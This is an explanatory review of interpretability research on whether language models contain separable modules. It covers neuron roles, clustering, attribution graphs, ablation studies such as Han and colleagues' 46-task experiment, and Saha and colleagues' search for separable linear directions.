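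In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also traced how neurons affect one another, in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, but some were polysemantic. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

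A neuron with a single function can still be part of a distributed representation. The "John" neuron is involved in at least two unrelated facts, and each of those facts probably involves other neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. A model with easily interpreted neurons can also have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running sum that passes between layers, where there is more need to save space.

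### Grouping neurons by their activity

A module would normally contain many neurons, so researchers have also looked for groups that become active together. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, searched for such groups in three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without deciding in advance which functions to look for. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each of a large set of instructions, relative to its own usual activity. They then divided the neurons into *K* groups and the instructions into *K* matching groups, so as to maximize

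*ξ* · *K* / Σₖ 1/(|*Uₖ*||*Sₖ*|)

Here *ξ* is the average response of neurons to the instructions in their own group, and |*Uₖ*| and |*Sₖ*| are the numbers of neurons and instructions in group *k*. Without the second factor, the best solution could be one huge group and several tiny ones. A tiny group makes the sum in the denominator large, which lowers the score. The algorithm starts from a rough grouping and moves each neuron to whichever group raises the score most. It then does the same for each instruction and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

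With ten groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, the method reached a score of 25.2, against 16.9 for the best of five standard clustering methods. That comparison favors Yu and colleagues because their algorithm maximizes that score. In a fairer test, a simple classifier predicted each instruction's task type using only the average activity of each group. With 15 groups, it was right for 82% of new instructions, compared with 79% for the best competing method. The groups also had recognizable subjects. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a programming group at *K* = 10 split at *K* = 20 into groups that included debugging and systems programming.

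These results show that different kinds of task produce different patterns of activity across the model. They are weaker evidence that the model has modules, because the method assigns every neuron to exactly one of *K* groups, however many functions the neuron serves, and would do the same to a thoroughly mixed network. The researchers also choose *K*, so the split of programming into smaller subjects may reflect that choice as much as the model's structure. Yu and colleagues present the single assignment as a simplification that identifies each neuron's main function, and their main experiments don't disable a group to see whether its function fails.

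Other studies have found that related features tend to lie close together in activation space. Yu and colleagues cite Templeton and co-workers' finding that sparse-autoencoder features cluster by meaning. Bricken and co-workers had earlier mapped their features in two dimensions and found that similar concepts tended to be neighbors. Leask and colleagues recount that the features for the days of the week form a circle in GPT-2. Some of this clustering may come from the autoencoder, since a feature that splits into several narrower versions produces a cluster of similar directions. Clustering also doesn't show that concepts are separable. Features that point in similar directions interfere with each other most, and a cluster for chemistry might still overlap with one for cookery.

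### Attribution graphs

Knowing which features are active doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million learned features replaced the neurons. These features were trained to reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it takes as input. For each prompt, the researchers kept the original model's attention patterns and added a correction wherever the copy's activations differed from the original's. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final answer, and removed the features that had little effect. The result is an attribution graph,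 with features as points and their effects on one another as arrows.

When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas. Because a graph describes the copy, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Claude answered "Sacramento".

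The researchers' best evidence for shared concepts comes from asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, while separate features tracked the language and selected the right word in it. Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs. The researchers then replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Claude gave a synonym in the right language each time, but the replacement features had to be about four times as strong as normal before the answer changed.

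They also ran translated paragraphs on many subjects through the model. Features in the middle layers were often active for a paragraph in more than one language, while features near the beginning and end of the model tended to be specific to one. The overlap between languages was greater than in a smaller model, particularly for English and Chinese. English still had an advantage, because the shared features for largeness often had a stronger direct effect on English words than on words in the other languages.

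Addition gave a similar result. To work out 36 + 59, Claude estimated the sum roughly and, in parallel, found the last digit using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The same feature was active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict when a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication, which is the sum of the volume number, ending in 6, and the year before the journal began, ending in 9. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

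Both cases are examples of a unified representation, in which a model reuses one mechanism for a concept wherever it needs that concept. This should help a model answer consistently across languages, although models still sometimes give conflicting answers. But the examples are not a random sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. If unified mechanisms are easier to trace than fragmented ones, the published cases will make the model look more unified than it is.

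### Active neurons and necessary neurons

A neuron may respond reliably to a subject without the model needing it for that subject. Its activation may be too weak to matter, or other neurons may supply the same information. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in the sub-networks that the router had chosen, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

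That result came from one model and left out a sub-network that is always on. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest version has many more neurons in total. Explaining a single token in that version would therefore involve hundreds of thousands of activations, even after removing those that don't matter.

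A neuron can also be essential without standing out for any particular subject. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models four prompts, one each on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems, and looked for neurons (including channels in the attention heads) that were among the most active on all four. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 90 of these "keystone neurons", or 0.0072% of the total. Silencing them reduced the model's score to zero on four benchmarks, one for each kind of task, while silencing 90 random neurons barely changed it. When they used different prompts, they found nearly the same set. Holding the neurons at their average activation was just as damaging as switching them off, so the model depends on how their activity varies from token to token.

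Keystone neurons don't form a module for any one skill, because every skill fails without them. A method that assigns each neuron to a single function, like that of Yu and colleagues, can't classify them properly. It is less clear what the model loses when they are silenced. One of the benchmarks is multiple choice, and random guessing would score about 25% on it, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. In Qwen3-8B, silencing 126 keystone neurons also reduced all four scores to zero, but the model became only moderately worse at predicting ordinary text. It may have kept some knowledge that it could no longer use to answer questions.

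### How far full explanation has come

Researchers have come close to a complete explanation only for networks that are tiny by comparison. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes work at the Alignment Research Center on networks trained to perform simple algorithms. The largest network the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and still do not fully understand it.

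The largest teams have narrowed their goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. A complete account had proved difficult, and practical tools had become more urgent because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and investigators need to know what a model was doing internally when it misbehaved. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

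One of the newer tools translates activation vectors into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe a vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses such tools for some of its monitoring, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main safeguard. These tools are also less suited to finding modules, because describing a vector doesn't show which neurons produced it or what would fail without them.

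## Disabling chosen neurons to see which skills fail

Disabling neurons shows whether a model needs them, but a large model has far too many combinations to try. Researchers have to pick a set that might serve one skill, disable it, and test that skill along with others. At first they mostly picked neurons by how active they were. Later studies estimate how much each neuron affects the answer, and one produced the strongest evidence so far that language models contain modules.

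### Choosing neurons by their activity

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied T5, an early language model from Google. They measured how well each neuron's activity predicted the answers to 576 small tests, such as telling two senses of a word apart or recognizing a true statement, and used correlations among neurons to divide each layer into groups. They then added random noise to the groups that best predicted the answers in four tests of language understanding. Disturbing about 3% of the model's groups lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points, to the level of guessing, while disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons did less harm. They measured the damage only on language understanding, so the experiment doesn't show whether other abilities would have survived. The groups' specialties were largely stable after about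 15% of training, while those of single neurons took until about 75%.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test called a localizer from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the brain's language regions by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in language models and silenced the units (entries in the vector that each layer passes on) whose activity differed most. This reduced language performance more than silencing the same number of other units did. A similar search for reasoning units gave mixed results.

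A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more discouraging results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, it compared the models' activity on stories about a false belief with their activity on stories about an outdated photograph. For mathematics, it compared hard sums with easy ones. Silencing the top 1% of units from these comparisons did not harm performance significantly more than silencing random units, or even the least active ones. Silencing the mathematics units also harmed theory of mind more than silencing the theory-of-mind units did.

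Four of those models were among the six in which Han and colleagues later found modules, so the conflict probably comes from how each team chose and disabled its neurons. Choosing neurons by their activity is risky because a few units in any large model have values up to 20 times those of their neighbors. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a localizer tends to select these outliers, and that disturbing them harms a model on any task. Single entries of the running sum also have no special role, so there is little reason to expect a skill to correspond to particular entries.

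### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Han and colleagues instead chose neurons inside the feed-forward blocks, and chose them by their estimated effect on the answer. Their method, attribution patching, needs minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one detail and have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". The model processes both versions, and each neuron *i* gets the score

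*aᵢ* = (*zᵢ* − *zᵢ*′) · ∂*L*/∂*zᵢ*

Here *zᵢ* is the neuron's activation for the original version and *zᵢ*′ is its activation for the alternative. *L* is the model's preference for the original answer, measured as that answer's raw score minus the other's. The gradient ∂*L*/∂*zᵢ* is the rate at which that preference changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2. Its score is (3 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5, so lowering its activation from 3 to 0.5 should reduce the preference for "are" by about 0.5. A neuron with the same activations but a gradient of zero has a score of zero, because its activity doesn't affect the verb.

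Measuring these effects exactly would require running the model again for every neuron, and the models in this study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation. It assumes that the preference changes linearly with the activation, which is often wrong for large changes, so the researchers still have to disable the chosen neurons and check.

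### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues wrote or adapted minimal pairs for 46 tasks in four domains. Each domain matches a network that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain. Eight tasks tested language, and 20 tested formal reasoning, which covered arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as how someone feels after winning a competition. The researchers used six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they kept only the problems that a model solved in both versions, added up each neuron's scores at the last token before the answer, and selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest totals.

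The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons in both tasks' sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In the smallest model, where each set has 1,311 neurons, 12.9% would mean about 300 shared neurons and 3.0% about 76. Two random sets of that size would share one or two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than expected by chance, though far fewer than tasks in the same domain. The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so if each domain's neurons form a module, the modules are intermingled. Only the language neurons were also common in early layers.

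The researchers then ran an ablation for every ordered pair of tasks. For example, to test neurons chosen for an addition task on a problem about computer code, they ran the code problem but gave those neurons the activations they would have had for the alternative version of the same problem. If the model relies on these neurons to tell the two versions apart, it should then lean toward the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't. The table gives the results by domain.

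| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The evidence for a separate module is clearest for language. Disabling language neurons barely affected reasoning, and disabling the neurons for other domains lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Because there were losses in both directions, this is a double dissociation, and all six models showed the same overall pattern. The evidence for a social module is much weaker. Disabling neurons from other domains lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, about half the drop from disabling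 social neurons, and neither of the social comparisons was statistically significant.

In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they instead set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

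### Could the prompts explain the result?

Tasks in one domain use similar words, so the neurons might reflect subject matter instead of reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks automatically, once by shared neurons and once by prompt similarity. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the four domains and 0 means chance, grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with the best of four similarity measures.

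They also applied the whole procedure to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a reasoning problem. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap between them, compared with an average of 4.4 times for the large models. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks. The prompts alone therefore don't produce the four groups. GPT-2 is less useful for explaining why larger models have them, because attribution patching can only find neurons that move a model between two answers, and GPT-2 hardly reacts to the change in the problem. GPT-2 is also hundreds of times smaller and wasn't later trained to follow instructions, so its failure at the reasoning tasks is only one of several differences.

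Prompt format may account for some of the overlap among physical tasks. Seven of the nine share a template that gives two solved examples and then asks about a third case, so they may rely on the same neurons to pick a label from the examples. Three of the social tasks use a similar template, so these neurons could also help explain why physical reasoning overlaps with other domains more than any other group does.

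### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues studied a related question and got a less clear-cut result. In five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared formal linguistic tasks, which test the form of language, with functional ones, which require using language to reason or recall facts. The five formal tasks included matching a verb to its subject and forming the plural of an invented word. The five functional tasks included tracking which box an object is in and naming a country's capital.

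For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that lets the model do the task. They ranked the connections with a refined version of attribution patching and kept adding the highest-ranked ones until the circuit was at least 85% faithful. Faithfulness is

*F* = (*m_C* − *m*₀)/(*m* − *m*₀)

where *m* is the full model's score, *m*₀ is its score on the alternative inputs, and *m_C* is its score when only the circuit carries signals from the original input and all other connections carry signals from the alternative. If the full model scores 0.6, the alternative gives −0.6 and the circuit gives 0.42, faithfulness is 1.02/1.2, or 85%. Silencing neurons can show that a model needs them. A faithful circuit shows that a set of connections is also enough to distinguish the two versions.

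The circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of the model's connections on average, depending on the task. The median overlap was 15% between two formal circuits and 11% between a formal and a functional one. If language had its own module, the formal circuits should have overlapped heavily with each other and hardly at all with the functional ones. Only circuits for closely related tasks overlapped much. The circuits for naming a country's capital and for naming the country of a given capital overlapped by 43%, and those for three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects overlapped by an average of 27%.

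Every circuit also included every feed-forward block in the model, a common part that Hanna and colleagues call a backbone. Removing the backbone's connections from the comparison shrank the circuits by half or more, but the median overlap across all tasks fell only from 11% to 10%, so the circuits were only slightly more distinct without it.

The division between formal and functional tasks did appear in tests of how well each task's circuit performed other tasks. A formal task's circuit recovered a median of 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and a functional task's circuit recovered 14% on another functional task. When one task was formal and the other functional, the medians were 1% and 5%. Grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them put all the formal tasks together. Still, a circuit that recovers 11% of the model's performance on another task can hardly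 do that task, so this is evidence that formal tasks share some mechanisms, not that a single mechanism handles grammar.

### Why the two studies differ

Much of the difference may come from how many components each team counted. When Han and colleagues selected more neurons, the domains looked less separate:

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domain | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
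| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The bottom row is close to Hanna and colleagues' 15% and 11%, which also have a ratio of 1.4. Their circuits have to include enough of the model to perform the task, so they contain many moderately important connections as well as the most important ones. If this explains the similarity, the most influential neurons for a skill are specialized, and the many weaker contributors serve several skills. The match isn't exact, because the circuits contain at most about 3% of connections, and counting connections is different from counting neurons.

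The choice of tasks also matters, especially for language. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of 67 types in seven models and selected the 1% of units that responded most differently to each type. Silencing these units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, against 1.7 for random units, though the average loss ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 types. The main overlap was among types involving agreement, the matching of forms in phrases such as "these men" or "the key is". Two types of agreement between a determiner and a noun shared 69% of their units on average, and even different kinds of agreement shared 15–23%. Sentence types involving quantifiers shared almost none.

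Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, three of them between a determiner and a noun. Only two of Hanna and colleagues' five formal tasks test agreement. Testing more kinds of grammar would probably have made Han and colleagues' language domain look less unified, but their narrow choice of tasks wouldn't explain why the language neurons overlap so little with the reasoning neurons. Hanna and colleagues' functional group has the opposite problem, since it combines recalling facts, comparing years and tracking objects. If reasoning has several modules, we have no reason to expect these tasks to share one.

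Larger models might be more modular, but the evidence is inconclusive. Among Han and colleagues' six models, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap between them was lowest at 24 and 70 billion parameters, highest in one of the models with 32 billion, and in between at 123 billion. Hanna and colleagues' models were all much smaller, and neither study compared small and large models from the same family. Jamaa and colleagues did test Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters, but their localizers failed to identify specialized units.

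Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with individual neurons and again found low overlap but a clear division in what the circuits could do. But their "neurons" were entries in the output vectors of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Those outputs are added to the running sum, where two tasks could share a mechanism without it lining up with the same entries. Low overlap among these entries is therefore weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than low overlap among the neurons Han and colleagues used. The two studies agree most closely on effects on behavior, which depend less on exactly which components the researchers include in a set.

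### What the ablations leave out

Attribution patching gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active for both versions of a problem, however much the model needs it. For example, neurons that recognize subtraction may behave identically in "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =", which makes the first factor in the formula zero. Neurons that every skill uses, for reading the question or producing an answer, will often score zero for the same reason. The method therefore leaves out much of what different domains might share, which makes them look more separate than they are. Hanna and colleagues' circuits have the same limitation, because everything outside a circuit keeps running on a nearly identical input.

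Replacing a neuron's activation with its value for the alternative version changes nothing if the two values are equal. A language task could therefore depend on an arithmetic neuron that stays constantly active and still show no loss in this test. Setting neurons to zero or to their average activity would disturb such a neuron. Han and colleagues tried both in Qwen2.5-32B, and the average loss in other domains stayed below one point. This is good evidence that other domains don't need the selected neurons, but it can't reveal shared neurons that the method never selected.

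The same check also makes the modules look weaker because replacing the neurons' values with zeros or averages caused a loss of only 1.5 to 8.5 points on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 5.6 to 32.9 when the neurons carried information from the alternative version. The model can often get missing information from elsewhere, so removing information does less damage than supplying false information, which can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A loss of eight points leaves most of the function intact, so these neurons are at best part of a module. Disabling more neurons does more damage, but less selectively. With the top 5% of neurons carrying the alternative values, the loss in Qwen2.5-32B reached 43 points within a domain and nearly 17 points outside it.

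The overlap of 12.9% is also low for tasks that supposedly use one module, since two tasks in the same domain share fewer than a quarter of their most important neurons. Unreliable rankings could explain some of this low overlap, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues, using a different method, found that 63–95% of the units they selected with half of the data for one type of sentence were also selected with the other half. A domain may be better described as a group of tasks with partly overlapping neurons than as a single module. This arrangement is compatible with damage that impairs specific skills. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that intervening on models' components and activations reproduced particular symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, but concludes that language generation relies on a "densely entangled, distributed architecture".

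Other ways of dividing a model's skills may fit the evidence as well. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports ablations in 13 models and presents evidence that theory of mind is functionally integrated with pragmatics, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Pragmatics doesn't fit neatly into either language or social reasoning.

### The same skill learned twice

All four domains are broad skills, and even if a skill is separable, each concept or fact within it might not be stored in one place. An older experiment shows that a network can duplicate even a simple function.

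Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among a network's weights. They trained a small network on a task, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that switched each weight on or off. They trained the mask to reduce errors on one chosen function and penalized every weight left on, so the mask kept only the weights that function needed. When a network learned both to add and to multiply two-digit numbers, the masks for the two operations shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between. The network had specialized to some extent, even though both operations used the same inputs and outputs.

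To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The networks could have used one addition mechanism for both pairs, but they learned two. The researchers removed every weight the first sum needed and tested both sums again. In a recurrent network, accuracy fell to 2% on the first sum and stayed at 100% on the second. Removing the second sum's weights had the reverse effect. This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two copies of the same function. Later researchers call this a fractured representation, in which several disconnected mechanisms do the same job in different contexts.

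Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the network must first bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same form, and ordinary weights have to move and transform the data at the same time. They found similar duplication in harder problems. When they masked transformers trained on school mathematics to keep only the weights needed for easy problems, the transformers did worse on hard problems that follow the same rules. The network apparently used extra weights for particular cases instead of one general procedure.

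Language models may do better, since all text enters through the same input and attention can move information between positions. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic problems written in numerals and in words use many of the same neurons, and the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were active in tables and citations as well as sums. These findings suggest reuse across formats, but none of the 46 tasks tests whether a model uses the same neurons for a given fact when the question is reworded, which matters most for contradictions.

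## Looking for separable directions instead of separate neurons

The two-neuron example showed that two functions can be separable even when silencing neurons can't separate them. Saha and colleagues argue that the same is true of many trained networks, and they developed a way to search for the directions involved.

### Three tests of modularity

The method uses a square table of weights *Q* to express a layer's activation vector *h* in new coordinates, which it divides into three blocks:

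*z* = *Qh* = [*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_rest]

Blocks A and B should each contain what their function needs, and the remainder holds everything else the layer represents. To disable function A, the researchers set block A to zero and map the result back with the inverse of *Q*.

The tests differ only in which matrices they allow for *Q*. For unit-level modularity, *Q* may only reorder the neurons, so each neuron belongs to a single block. For orthogonal modularity, *Q* may rotate the space, so the blocks are perpendicular subspaces and each can involve every neuron. For linear modularity, *Q* may be any invertible matrix that doesn't stretch the space too unevenly, so the subspaces need not be perpendicular. Reordering is a special case of rotation, which is a special case of an invertible map, so a network that passes a stricter test should also pass the looser ones.

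The loosest test can separate directions that overlap. In the two-neuron layer, for example, A could lie along (1, 1)/√2 and B along (1, 0). No rotation can remove A without weakening B, but a linear map can recover both strengths exactly. A's strength is √2 times the second activation, and B's is the first activation minus the second. With A at strength 2 and B at strength 1, the activations are (2.41, 1.41). Setting A's strength to zero and mapping back gives (1, 0), which is B at full strength.

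This freedom is questionable when two directions nearly coincide, because a map can then separate them only by magnifying tiny differences. A map's condition number is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector divided by the smallest. It is 1 for a rotation, about 2.4 in the example, and about 115 for a map that separates two directions 1° apart. The linear test therefore limits the condition number.

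### How training finds the map

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues train *Q* together with two simple readouts. One must solve task A using only block A, and the other must solve task B using only block B. The loss doesn't reward selective damage, but they use an estimate of selective damage to choose among saved versions of *Q*. They then run the whole network on new trials with one block set to zero at every time step.

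Pretrained vision and language models have no such pair of tasks, so the researchers use examples that match in one respect and differ in another. Each sentence *x* comes with a paraphrase, which keeps the meaning, and a sentence with the same grammatical pattern but different content. The loss for the meaning block is

*L*_A = −average of log [ exp(*s*(*x*, *x*⁺)/*τ*) / Σ exp(*s*(*x*, *x*⁻)/*τ*) ]

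Here *s* is the similarity of two sentences within the block, *x*⁺ is the paraphrase, the *x*⁻ are other sentences, and *τ* is a constant that sets how much weight the loss gives to the other sentences most similar to the original. The loss falls as the paraphrase moves closer to the original and the other sentences move away. The syntax block uses the same loss, with the grammatical match in place of the paraphrase.

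### Recurrent networks with two kinds of neuron

The clearest results come from networks of 256 neurons that learned 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. Saha and colleagues compared pointing away from a stimulus with pointing to the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that have no computation in common. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose activations are always positive, and others used tanh neurons, whose activations lie between −1 and 1. In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons varied much more during one task than during the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks. Yang and co-workers, who introduced these tasks in 2019, had seen the same contrast and concluded that tanh networks lack modular structure.

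The double-dissociation index tests this conclusion:

DDI = max(0, min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(*δ*_A, *δ*_B))

Δ_A is the loss of accuracy on task A when block A is off, and δ_A is the loss on task A when block B is off. The index is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended losses, so it is positive only if both ablations are selective. A random direction counts as correct one time in five, so the index can't go much above 0.8 when ablation reduces the network to guessing.

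| How neurons are divided | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By the best reordering found | 0.59–0.73 | 0.08 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, silencing the neurons for one task damaged performance on the other so much that the index was zero, but removing directions instead produced a double dissociation. The softplus networks passed every test. They scored slightly lower with linear maps than with rotations, which must be a failure of the search, because every rotation is also a permitted linear map. The difference between the tanh and softplus networks fits Dorrell and colleagues' theory, in which separate neurons save energy only if activity can't be negative, though that theory also requires a penalty on activity.

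Another task needed the loosest test. Ten tanh networks saw noisy evidence about motion and color at the same time, and a cue told them which to report. Neither reordering nor rotation separated the two functions, but a linear map with 15 dimensions for each gave an index of 0.28. The average accuracies show how selective the damage was:

| What is disabled | Motion | Color |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
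| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Color block | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the networks lost nearly all their ability to report motion without the motion block, and most of their ability to report color without the color block. Disabling the remainder also lowered the score on each task by 15 points. Each task therefore has its own block but also depends on activity outside both blocks.

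Being able to read information from a direction is also weak evidence that the network needs that direction. In these networks, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence. It accounted for 77% of the variation in that strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

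The researchers also studied Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer. They rendered photographs in the styles of paintings, so that each test image had 99 others showing the same scene and 99 in the same style. For each image, they found the 99 nearest neighbors in the style block and in the content block, and counted how many shared its style. Style selectivity is the proportion in the style block divided by the proportion in the content block, so a score of 1 means no separation. It was 1.1 after reordering, 7.2 after rotation and 16.1 after a linear map. Content selectivity was 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3, respectively. Most other vision models followed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family, few of the nearest neighbors in either block shared the image's style.

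The language experiments used Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion. In the syntax test, a sentence's grammatical match was hidden among 70 paraphrases of the sentence. The syntax score is

(*r*_syn − *r*_sem)/*r*_syn

where *r*_syn and *r*_sem are how often the match came first in the syntax block and in the meaning block. A score of 0.94 means that the meaning block succeeded only 6% as often as the syntax block. The meaning score reverses the roles, with one paraphrase among 70 grammatical matches.

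| Model | Reordering (syntax / meaning) | Rotation (syntax / meaning) | Linear map (syntax / meaning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

The low scores for reordering are compatible with Han and colleagues' finding of specialized neurons inside feed-forward blocks. Saha and colleagues instead used the output of the second-to-last layer, averaged over all tokens. That output is part of the transformer's residual stream, the running sum that each layer adds to, so there was little reason to expect individual entries to specialize.

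A bigger limitation is that nobody tested these models with a block disabled. The scores show that one block is better than the other for finding a certain kind of match, but not that the model needs the syntax block to handle grammar. They are also ratios, so they can be high even if both blocks usually fail. Shared vocabulary may explain part of the result, because paraphrases often reuse words from the original, and the published examples of matching grammar share small words such as "through" and "when". Saha and colleagues call behavioral tests the natural next step.

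### Could the map create the separation?

A flexible enough map can find almost any structure in a network. To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers often learn a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, swap one variable's value between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. In experiments, they obtained a perfect match even in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. When they allowed only linear maps, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model.

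Restricting *Q* to linear maps therefore excludes the worst cases, but a linear map with thousands of dimensions is still flexible. Saha and colleagues ran several controls to test whether their method would find separation where none exists. For each of the ten motion-and-color networks, they made 100 random maps that stretched the space exactly as much as the learned map did. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers reached only 0.01.

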